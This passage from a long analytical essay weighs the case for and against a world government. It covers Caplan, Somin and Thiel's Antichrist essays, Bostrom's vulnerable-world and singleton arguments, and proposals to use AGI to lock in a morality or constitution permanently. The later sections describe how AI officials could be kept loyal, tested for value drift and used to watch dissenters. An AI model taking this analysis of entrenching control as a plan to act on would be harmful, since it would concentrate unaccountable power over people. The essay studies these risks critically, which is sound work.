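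Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect us from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy but might later turn totalitarian, and by then no free country would be left outside it. In a 2008 Econlib post, he repeated that people who look to world government for protection from global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a greater one.

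### Nowhere else to go

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the law professor Ilya Somin calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world and supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders. He opposes world government because he values migration so highly. He argues that a voter has almost no chance of deciding an election, so it is rational for most voters to learn little about policy. Someone who moves to another country chooses the government they will live under, and so has a good reason to find out about it first. Under a single world government, nobody could make that choice because there would be no other government to move to.

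Somin also thinks that governments behave better when they have to compete for workers and investment, and that they copy what succeeds elsewhere. He suggests that the end of dictatorship in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire democracy in Latin America. The same could apply to moral reforms. When one country abolishes a punishment or gives a group new rights, people elsewhere can see what happens, and those who prefer the new rules can sometimes move there. Soloviev's dissenters can't set an example in this way because they are banished to the desert.

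A federation might avoid some of this by leaving its members to make most of their own laws. Somin concedes that it could even give people more choice than they have now, if it removed barriers to migration between members. But he doubts whether the members would keep their powers. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government has tended to grow, especially during crises.

He then considers a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and says that this adds up to a 37 per cent chance over a century. The risk is actually about 63 per cent, and 37 per cent is the chance that the democracy survives. The higher figure strengthens his point, but a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance each year of ending would be just as likely to end within a century. Somin therefore needs a reason why democracy would be harder to recover than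 to lose, and Caplan's point that a world state would have no neighbours provides one. When one country loses its freedom today, others can shelter its exiles and sometimes help them. Somin adds that a tyrant with the only nuclear weapons in the world could use them on a rebellious city without fearing retaliation.

He also guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two is "far less than 50 percent", even if a world government is established. But he thinks that people who would take precautions against an unlikely environmental disaster should take them against an unlikely political one.

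### Ruling by fear of catastrophe

Kant, Caplan and Somin mostly discuss what a world state would do once it existed. Thiel is more interested in why people would agree to one. He and Sam Wolfe have written two essays for First Things, an American religious magazine. *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) looks at four works of fiction for ideas about how the Antichrist might take over the world and whether science would help him.

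Thiel and Wolfe argue that the atomic bomb made world government, once a distant hope, look like a necessity. The 1946 film *One World or None* presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, the pacifist billionaire Ozymandias fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the frightened Americans and Soviets form a world government. Thiel and Wolfe conclude from this that the way to secure power is "to scare us about the future".

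Thiel and Wolfe think *Watchmen* stops too early to show the harm unification would do. In the Japanese comic *One Piece*, a World Government has ruled for eight hundred years. It suppresses old technology that resembles ours, and orders the execution of a scientist who reveals this. Thiel and Wolfe want to replace the question "One world or none?" with "Antichrist or Armageddon?", to which a Christian can answer "Neither".

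Thiel explained the point of the new question in a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024. The old wording makes world government look like the only alternative to destruction, whereas the new one makes both options look bad and pushes people to search for a third. This is a fair point about wording, but it does not establish that a third option exists. Thiel also gave more ordinary reasons, close to Somin's. Nobody could leave a world state, so taxes would be high. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, it might have to monitor every keystroke.

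*The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) instead targets the theologian Hans Küng, who wanted the world's religions to agree on a shared ethic because he believed that nations could not have peace until religions did. Thiel and Wolfe compare him to Soloviev's emperor, who promises peace and writes a book that every party can accept. They quote the philosopher Robert Spaemann, who mocked Küng in 1996 for finding a reasonable middle path between every pair of opposites. This criticism is closer to the fear of a fixed morality than any argument about bombs is. But Küng relied on dialogue and did not ask for a government to enforce the result. An ethic that people remain free to criticise and revise is not closed in the sense used here.

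The essay also suggests that Pope Benedict XVI suspected Küng of being the Antichrist. One of its clues is that Benedict twice mentioned the emperor's honorary degree from Tübingen, where Küng taught. Benedict had taught there too, as Thiel and Wolfe acknowledge, so this is weak evidence. The Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) objects that Thiel has misunderstood Benedict and is using him to support his own vision.

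### What Soloviev wrote

In the Hoover interview, Thiel says that Soloviev left a "plot hole" because the story never properly explains how the Antichrist takes over. Thiel proposes that the Antichrist would come to power by constantly talking about Armageddon, drawing on the fear of weapons that nobody could have imagined in 1900. He calls this addition to the story a speculative thesis.

Thiel is right that there is a gap in Soloviev's story, above all over America's accession. But Soloviev gives a better account of why people consent than Thiel allows. Peace, food and an agreeable book win them over, and Soloviev writes of the book, "For it is necessary to be agreeable to be accepted." People in the story fear wars and revolutions because they have already lived through them, and the emperor gains support by ending them. Fear of technology plays no part. When the magician Apollonius brings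 down fire from the sky by a partly scientific method, the crowds enjoy it.

Soloviev's emperor also does not preach doom. He complains that Christ "threatened the earth with the Day of Judgment", and promises mercy instead. *The Pope and the Antichrist* quotes this complaint and criticises Küng for discouraging thoughts about the end of the world. In 2024, then, Thiel's warning sign was a leader who talks about catastrophe all the time, but by 2026 it was a theologian who discouraged thinking about it. A ruler could do both, by frightening people with viruses and bombs while telling them to forget about God's judgement. But if both alarm and reassurance count as signs of the Antichrist, the test will rule out very few politicians.

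Soloviev is therefore better evidence for the general claim that people might welcome a world ruler than for the claim that regulators will frighten them into accepting one. Oppenheimer and the 1946 film are much better evidence for the second claim. They show that intelligent people did argue, out of fear of a new weapon, that a world government was needed, although none was formed.

### Replies from theologians

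Thiel lectured on the Antichrist near the Vatican in Rome in March 2026. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the Catholic universities first associated with the lectures later denied official involvement. Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the plan to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). He also wrote a piece whose title asked whether Thiel should be burned at the stake, as The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* reports. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* complains that the 2026 essay calls theologians "antichrist" for believing in peace and dialogue between religions.

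The theologian Douglas Farrow gives a fuller answer in *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026). He says that in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and is destroyed there, so "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is not a biblical choice and the only possible answer is "both". Farrow also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show no interest in Jesus Christ, which is much the same challenge that Soloviev's Elder John puts to the emperor.

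Farrow's title refers to the katechon, a mysterious restrainer that holds back lawlessness in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* quotes Thiel describing it as the force that "holds back the totalitarian one-world state". Farrow thinks Thiel and Wolfe have given this role to the technology entrepreneur, who is supposed to keep inventing too fast for any world power to catch up. He asks who will restrain the restrainer, and points out that Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded, already handles enormous amounts of public and private information, including police records.

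These objections matter a great deal for understanding what Paul or John meant, but less for the political argument, which still holds if we replace "Antichrist" with "world dictator". Farrow's remark about Palantir is the exception, because it concerns power. Someone who fears that a government will monitor every keystroke ought to explain why it is safe to sell governments better tools for analysing data. Caplan would be less troubled, since he thinks surveillance does little to prolong totalitarian rule and that the real danger to such regimes comes from secret doubters inside the party.

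### Thiel's business interests

Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, makes the financial objection in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026). He describes Thiel's Antichrist as a composite of everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments, which include Palantir and many AI companies. He reports that Thiel considers the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky unwitting "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere, but objects that it closes the debate, because nobody can calmly discuss a carbon price with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist.

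Lichtenberg is right about this effect, but he attributes too much to the 2026 essay. He says it describes a leader who builds international systems of regulation and uses existential risk to justify them. The essay briefly mentions climate change, AI and nuclear weapons as dangers that young people fear, but it doesn't mention regulators or name any AI safety researcher. The argument about fear comes from *Voyages* and Thiel's talks.

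A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false. Caplan warned in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doom could lead to world government, and Kant had objected to universal monarchy two centuries earlier. Thiel also says things that don't obviously serve his interests. He told the Hoover Institution that the United States is a natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the restrainer, and he accepts that some new technologies are dangerous, though he thinks not developing them may be more dangerous. His friend Joe Lonsdale offers a weaker defence in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He asks readers to consider Thiel's record of successful bets, but an early investment in Facebook is little evidence that Thiel is right about world government.

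The main weakness in Thiel's case is the step from a global regulator to a world state. Somin, who shares his conclusion, provides a counterexample in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments accepted common rules to curb the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, and they remained separate states. Somin thinks a few major powers could handle other global problems in the same way. Thiel would need to show that rules for AI or biological weapons are different, perhaps because they would require much more intrusive policing.

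He also argues that we should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody else is worried about him. Neglect may be a good reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger large. Caplan is more careful, and concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. On his figures, uniting a world that would otherwise stay divided adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of a totalitarian millennium. If that millennium would be as bad as extinction, uniting the world is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 25 points. If it would be a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 2.5 points.

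## The view that a united world is needed for safety

Uniting the world can prevent much extinction risk only if a divided world is in serious danger. Nick Bostrom has given two reasons to think it may be. Somebody may invent a weapon that is too easy to make, or competition may slowly breed out everything we value. He doesn't conclude from either that people should set up a world government now, but anyone who wants to keep the world divided has to answer both.

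When Bostrom introduced the singleton, he said it could be good, bad or neutral. It could contain an enormous variety of people with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and they could elect its leaders. A singleton run by a machine might guarantee everyone's security and otherwise go almost unnoticed. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, where everyone would be better off if all sides held back but each side has a reason not to.

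One of Bostrom's examples has no government. In it, a moral code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, outsiders are at a disadvantage, so even people who don't believe in it have a reason to adopt it. If it spread to everybody and directed their behaviour closely enough, Bostrom would call the result a singleton. A morality could then become universal and very hard to leave, and there would be no emperor whose overthrow could end it.

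### A weapon anyone could make

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one only by luck. His example is the nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments could have banned glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Among billions of people, a few would have destroyed cities out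 of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

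An easily made bomb is only one kind of black ball. Another would be a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. A third would be something profitable that billions of people do, causing a little harm each time.

Bostrom considers four remedies and finds little promise in two of them. Stopping all research would be nearly impossible and ruinously expensive. Changing people's motives would help little against a weapon that is easy to make, because a few people intent on destruction may be enough. He guesses that halving their number would cut this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The other two remedies are policing and global governance. Policing at home won't stop two rival governments from attacking each other, and a treaty between governments won't by itself stop one person working alone in a laboratory. Preventing the release of a virus that one person could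 make and that could kill billions would require both, since one country that refused to watch its citizens closely enough would endanger everybody.

He describes what such policing might look like. Everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

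Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, and says only that the reason to favour them strengthens roughly in proportion to the probability of the hypothesis.

The police in this argument need very little morality, because they have to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. But a system that can do this reliably can also suppress a new moral opinion while it still has few supporters. Someone like Bergson's saint, who starts with a handful of followers, would have to wear a tag like everyone else. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could allow a dominant ideology to impose itself on every part of life, and that people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide. If a bad enough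 ideology captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

### Competition with nobody in charge

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, leaves sudden disasters aside and asks where uninterrupted competition might lead. He imagines uploads, human minds running as software, which can copy themselves almost instantly. Their population can therefore outgrow any economy, until most of them earn barely enough to exist. To stay competitive, they hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but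 do nothing except drudgery, because humour, love, art and friendship no longer help anyone to compete.

A single country could try to prevent this by taxing the outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy life. But it would produce less than its rivals, and they would eventually marginalise it or force it to give up the policy. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy going, because it has no outside competitors.

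If he is right, a divided world could also lock in a bad future, even if nobody wanted it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future" and cites the spread of farming as a precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over it. This kind of outcome could last indefinitely if technology stopped advancing, because the same practices would keep their advantage. Competition could also change what the people in charge want, so even if their descendants were later free to choose, their values would already have been shaped by competition.

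Assadi names three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a defensive advantage so great that a group can ignore its rivals, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before ships reached them. Suppose that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of arising if the ones before it have not. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, leaving aside extinction. Assadi doesn't assume that such a future would be bad, and suggests that coordination between states may be more promising than a world government.

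The evolution argument requires much more of a world authority's morality than the weapons argument does. To steer evolution, the authority has to decide which kinds of life are worth having and keep favouring them for as long as competition continues. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that it could control distant space colonies by giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and requiring colonists to give their offspring the same desire. These colonists would closely resemble the contented population whose designers chose its values. If the basic laws contained a serious moral mistake, the colonists would not want to correct it. Bostrom rejects a completely static society, and says that a singleton could permit experiments because it could still step in later. He also admits that creating a singleton may increase the risk that an oppressive regime becomes "global and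 permanent".

### Catastrophe against tyranny

The essay *Singleton* compares how much a world government would reduce existential risk with how much it would increase the risk of tyranny. The thresholds for Caplan's figures came from the same comparison. If unity lowers the risk of catastrophe by *c* percentage points and raises the risk of permanent tyranny by *t* percentage points, and the tyranny would be *w* times as bad as the catastrophe, then unity is the better choice when *c* is greater than *w* × *t*.

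Suppose, for illustration, that over the next few centuries a divided world has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, while a united world has a 10 per cent chance of each. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the divided world scores 22 and the united world scores 20, where lower is better. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

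| Assumption | Divided world | United world | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 22 | 20 | United |
| Unity lowers catastrophe only to 13% | 22 | 23 | Divided |
| Unity raises tyranny to 13% | 22 | 23 | Divided |
| Tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe | 21 | 15 | United |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe | 24 | 30 | Divided |

A change of three points in either risk would change which world looks safer, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely. The evolution argument would add a further risk to the divided world. If that risk were five points, the united world would still look safer after both of the three-point changes, with a score of 23 against 27.

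The value of *w* may matter most. Bostrom deliberately defines devastation to include disasters well short of extinction, and humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its population, terrible as that would be. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is ten times as bad as a disaster of that size should accept a one-point rise in the risk of tyranny only if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than ten points. The case for a united world is therefore much stronger if the weapons it would guard against could kill everyone than if they would kill a billion people.

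The table also treats unification as a single, final choice. One reason to wait is that a divided world can still unite later, whereas the subjects of a permanent tyranny can't separate. Bostrom answers that waiting may not be possible, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Even though the superpowers feared nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War, several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also suggests that better surveillance could catch people plotting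 a coup. Both points would make *t* smaller, though surveillance is unlikely to catch plotters who already run it.

### Antidotes and bad governments

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the fullest liberal reply, argues for political freedom and rapid progress. It mainly proposes looking for "antidotes" to dangerous technologies instead of watching everyone. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could all defeat an engineered virus. If every such technology has an antidote that can be discovered, developing many technologies at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives in time.

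The weak point is the time between discovering an antidote and using it. After an attacker releases a virus just once, a vaccine has to reach billions of people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is also pessimistic about defences because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, though it accepts that they could reduce some of the risks.

The essay makes a stronger case that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it well. Governments already have full authority to end their own subsidies for fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but many keep paying them because small, organised groups benefit. A world government would face the same pressures on a larger scale. This is a good reason to lower *c*, although rulers have a more direct interest in preventing their capital city from being blown up than in ending a farm subsidy. The essay adds that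 a world state would want terrible weapons of its own to deter rebels, and that governments committed many of the worst massacres in history within their own borders.

One reader of *Singleton* similarly objected that wars between states would become civil wars and fights between interest groups. The reply was that many countries look after their forests fairly well, while fishing fleets from many nations have devastated the seas, which no country controls. This comparison gives only weak support to world government, because a government can divide a forest into plots and hold one company responsible for each, which it can't do with fish.

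Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that repression could create more of the people it is supposed to stop. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens. If Bostrom is right that halving the number of would-be destroyers reduces the risk only slightly, doubling their number should not increase it much either. Ćirković also recommends mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can recognise those that would destroy civilisation and avoid developing them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable to easy weapons and warns against relying too much on governance.

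### Authority over a few dangers

There is some agreement on a more limited plan. Bostrom says his argument supports global authority only over problems where failure would devastate civilisation, and this authority need not make states cooperate on anything else. Governments could begin with biology by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies, and points out that agreements and monitoring have already restrained nuclear weapons.

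Another reader of *Singleton* suggested a body that isn't a sovereign state, and compared it to the medieval Catholic Church, which collected tithes across Europe while the kingdoms fought each other. It would make dangerous research visible everywhere, and its members would act together against any country that broke the rules. They would keep their own armies and most of their own laws, so the body would not be a world state. They could continue to disagree about punishment, religion or the treatment of animals, and learn from one another's mistakes.

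Bostrom warns that measures of this kind protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time. A virus that one person could make at home is still the difficult case. An authority whose only task was to prevent this might have to see into every home in the world. Any design that limits the authority's purpose would therefore also have to limit how it uses everything else it sees.

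## The view that advanced AI could hold a morality fixed

An authority that can see into every home would be less frightening if nobody could change its purpose. Human officials can't guarantee that its purpose will stay fixed, because they take bribes, change their minds and retire. AI systems might be able to, but a world state could then use them to preserve an entire moral code as easily as a ban on home-made viruses. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) mentions the possibility that AI could let a totalitarian regime last for an extremely long time.

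Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case for this view in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that once AGI exists, people could store a complicated set of values without loss and build institutions out of AI systems that would pursue those values faithfully. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The AI would only have to be about as capable as a person.

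They argue mainly about what people could do and only briefly discuss what people are likely to do. They accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. But they give a general reason to expect stability eventually. If the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will enter one sooner or later. The chance might fall over time, but they reply that if it became very small and stayed small, something must already have stabilised the world to some extent.

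### Storing a morality without loss

A written code can't cover cases that its writers never imagined. We can't find out, for example, what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. Judges have to interpret a code to apply it to new cases, and their interpretations gradually change what it requires. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a mind that can answer new questions. This might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. The founders could preserve almost any aim this way, such as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, or doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

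Computers can copy a digital file exactly, but hardware sometimes fails, and over millions of years even very rare errors would add up. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy independently errs 1 per cent of the time, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, because at least two must err together. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 0.001 per cent of the time, and each further pair of copies makes an error roughly thirty times rarer.

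Regular repairs make this far more effective. Suppose a state wants to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) for a billion years, and each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. A single bit would then have only a 0.4 per cent chance of never flipping. If the state keeps three copies of every bit and each day resets any copy that differs from the majority, about two million of the eight million billion bits will still end up wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving without an error.

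More efficient methods exist. Computers can also protect calculations as well as files, by doing each part several times and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes roughly *w* log *w* steps, which is manageable even if *w* is enormous.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but an earthquake that destroys a data centre damages every copy inside it. If copies are kept in many parts of the world and any lost ones are replaced, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

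Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the copies share. If a misleading argument fools every copy of a stored judge in one case in a thousand, the error rate will be at least 0.1 per cent, however many copies vote. That is about a hundred times the error rate of five independent copies. Error correction also preserves the founders' mistakes.

### Keeping AI officials loyal

A stored morality has no effect unless somebody acts on it, and today's institutions have to rely on people, who nearly always want other things too, such as status or survival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AI systems could eventually be more single-minded. Supervisors could also test them in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read their thoughts directly.

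This assumes a solution to the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of getting an AI to aim at what its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of it than AI companies do. The institution would not need AI that is much smarter than people. It could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could take as long as it liked to study how they work. Its AI would not have to match the founders' values exactly either. Someone who wants to preserve their values might well prefer an AI that mostly shares them to many human generations that each pass them on imperfectly.

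Even a loyal AI's values might drift. An AI official has to learn new facts and skills, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in people, learning may shift them. The concepts in a moral code can also stop fitting the world. For instance, a law that protects "persons" becomes unclear when someone creates a mind that shares its memories with a thousand others.

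The proposed remedy is to start a fresh copy of the original judge for each difficult case, one that has had no chance to drift and needs to learn only enough to decide that case. The institution could start several copies and present the arguments to each in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, something would be wrong. Less-informed copies would also check the more-informed ones by hearing an accurate summary of what those copies now wanted. If the less-informed copies were confident that this broke a rule they never wanted broken, the institution would treat the change as drift.

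By that last test, much moral progress would count as drift. Many people in the past would have rejected a fair summary of their descendants' beliefs about slavery or women's rights, confident that their descendants had gone wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that these methods can block both corruption and the results of honest reflection. They hope that most institutions would want to be open to reflection, but the test would be ideal for a state that wanted a closed morality.

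If an argument keeps dividing the judges, a very cautious institution could choose an option that is safe but not the best, then train simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it from everyone. It could even halt philosophy altogether. An incoherent moral code can therefore survive as long as nobody examines it.

Stopping philosophy while letting technology continue would be difficult, though. Suppose the code requires the state to create as much happiness as possible, and an engineer proposes a new kind of digital mind that is supposedly twice as happy for the same amount of energy. Somebody has to judge whether it really is happy. If they get this wrong, the state may follow its founders' instructions exactly and still fill the world with something they would not have valued. A state that feared such mistakes enough would have to stop technological progress as well.

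### Keeping everyone else from interfering

Loyal officials would still have to deal with people who were not loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power and can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs. It would not depend on human workers or soldiers, so a strike or a mutiny could not bring it down. Its opponents would have to attack it instead, and it could assign an AI to watch each of them.

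This would be expensive at first. In 2022, eight powerful AI chips, which together may do as much computation as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person all year would cost $87,600, compared with $140 for Bostrom's freedom tags. But in the past, the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the cost to between about $290 and $14,600. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect AGI to make the world much richer.

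They doubt that the institution would need to watch people this closely. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space, but it would probably not have to censor ideas, because dissenters could not threaten it. Bergson's saint could then preach freely and win over billions of people without changing what the state enforces, unless the founders had left the population a way to change it, such as a vote. Such a regime might look tolerant to anyone who judged it by how it treated dissidents.

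Natural disasters would still threaten such an institution. Ord estimated the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years, so an institution meant to last for millions of years must be much tougher than we are. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI systems would be, because diseases would not affect them and they could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption blocked the sun for years. In a billion years or more the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and they would have to move to other stars.

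Cybersecurity is one of the few threats that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not rule out. They wonder whether centralised power might allow a worldwide hack that would be impossible in a more divided world. Aliens could also be as powerful as the institution when the two first meet, though that meeting is probably billions of years away.

They consider the arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems could be given the right values and would keep them. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate and still survive. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They also say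 that the feasibility of such a society deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

That 20 per cent is the probability that such a society could be built, so the probability that one will be built is lower. Someone who accepts the figure, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that people would build such a society if they could, should put the probability of getting one at 2 per cent.

### A constitution that its authors can still interpret

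MacAskill applies this argument to politics in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He imagines a hegemon that wants to make its constitution permanent. The hegemon trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then either puts the AGI in charge of the country or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. The hegemon keeps copies of the AGI in several places. Because the working systems learn and change, it regularly reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who could tell Americans directly what the constitution meant.

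The comparison also shows the danger. Madison owned slaves, and a ghost of Madison who returned to his opinions of 1787 after every case would learn nothing from earlier cases. Reformers might persuade him in one case, but they would have to start again in the next. They could make lasting progress only if the founders had allowed earlier verdicts to bind later ones.

MacAskill thinks this could happen without a world state. A single country could lock in its own constitution and keep a permanent share of global power, or later become the dominant power. Two countries could also have their robots enforce a shared treaty, if each could inspect the other's AI closely enough to trust it. Both might welcome this as a way to avoid the damage of war.

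He also describes ways for values to last without an official code. If people stopped ageing, those in power when AGI arrived might still be in power long afterwards. In his example, Stalin could have uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. Even if the copies shared an ideology, they might disagree about which of them should be in charge.

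Parents and AI developers could pass on their values by design. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. MacAskill thinks moral progress may be similar, and that it could stop once people can choose the moral views of everyone they create.

People might also learn to alter their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of a doctrine that no evidence could ever weaken the belief. Ordinary people might face pressure to make themselves permanently unable to hold a view their neighbours detest. Some of these changes would remove any motive to reverse them, as when someone chooses to obey a certain teacher and to want to go on obeying.

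These mechanisms differ in how much they depend on a state. A constitution enforced by AGI needs a government that wants one, but parents designing their children and people modifying themselves could fix a morality through billions of private decisions. Opposing world government would do little to prevent that. A population of immortals would keep its disagreements as well as its convictions, so immortality alone might preserve a moral dispute for a very long time without resolving it.

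### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need all this technology at the start. If the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for ten years, they may be able to use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone knows how to make a regime permanent.

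Whether it works depends on how the risk changes from one term to the next. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first term, and this chance halves every term, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 81 per cent. Most of the danger is at the beginning, so a regime that gets through its first three terms, which take 70 years, has about a 98 per cent chance of never falling.

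If the risk stays at 10 per cent per term, the chance of survival tends towards zero, but extremely slowly, because the terms keep doubling in length. Seventeen terms last about 1.3 million years, and the regime would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If every term lasted only ten years, its chance of surviving even a thousand years would be about 0.003 per cent. The regime could therefore last for an extremely long time without reducing its risk per term, as long as the terms kept doubling.

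To double the length of each term in power, a regime has to keep finding ways to reduce its yearly risk of losing power, and new dangers may appear faster than it can deal with old ones. MacAskill has shown how short-term power could become permanent, but he offers no evidence about how often it would. Attempts to hold on to power are common in history, as he says, but they have rarely doubled a regime's security every few decades.

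Leaders could also bring this about without intending to. MacAskill suggests that if the United States leads the world into the age of AGI, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on liberal ideas, the country's founders may have shaped the very distant future. They could not have known that machines might one day enforce their principles.

### Whether developers can choose an AI's aims

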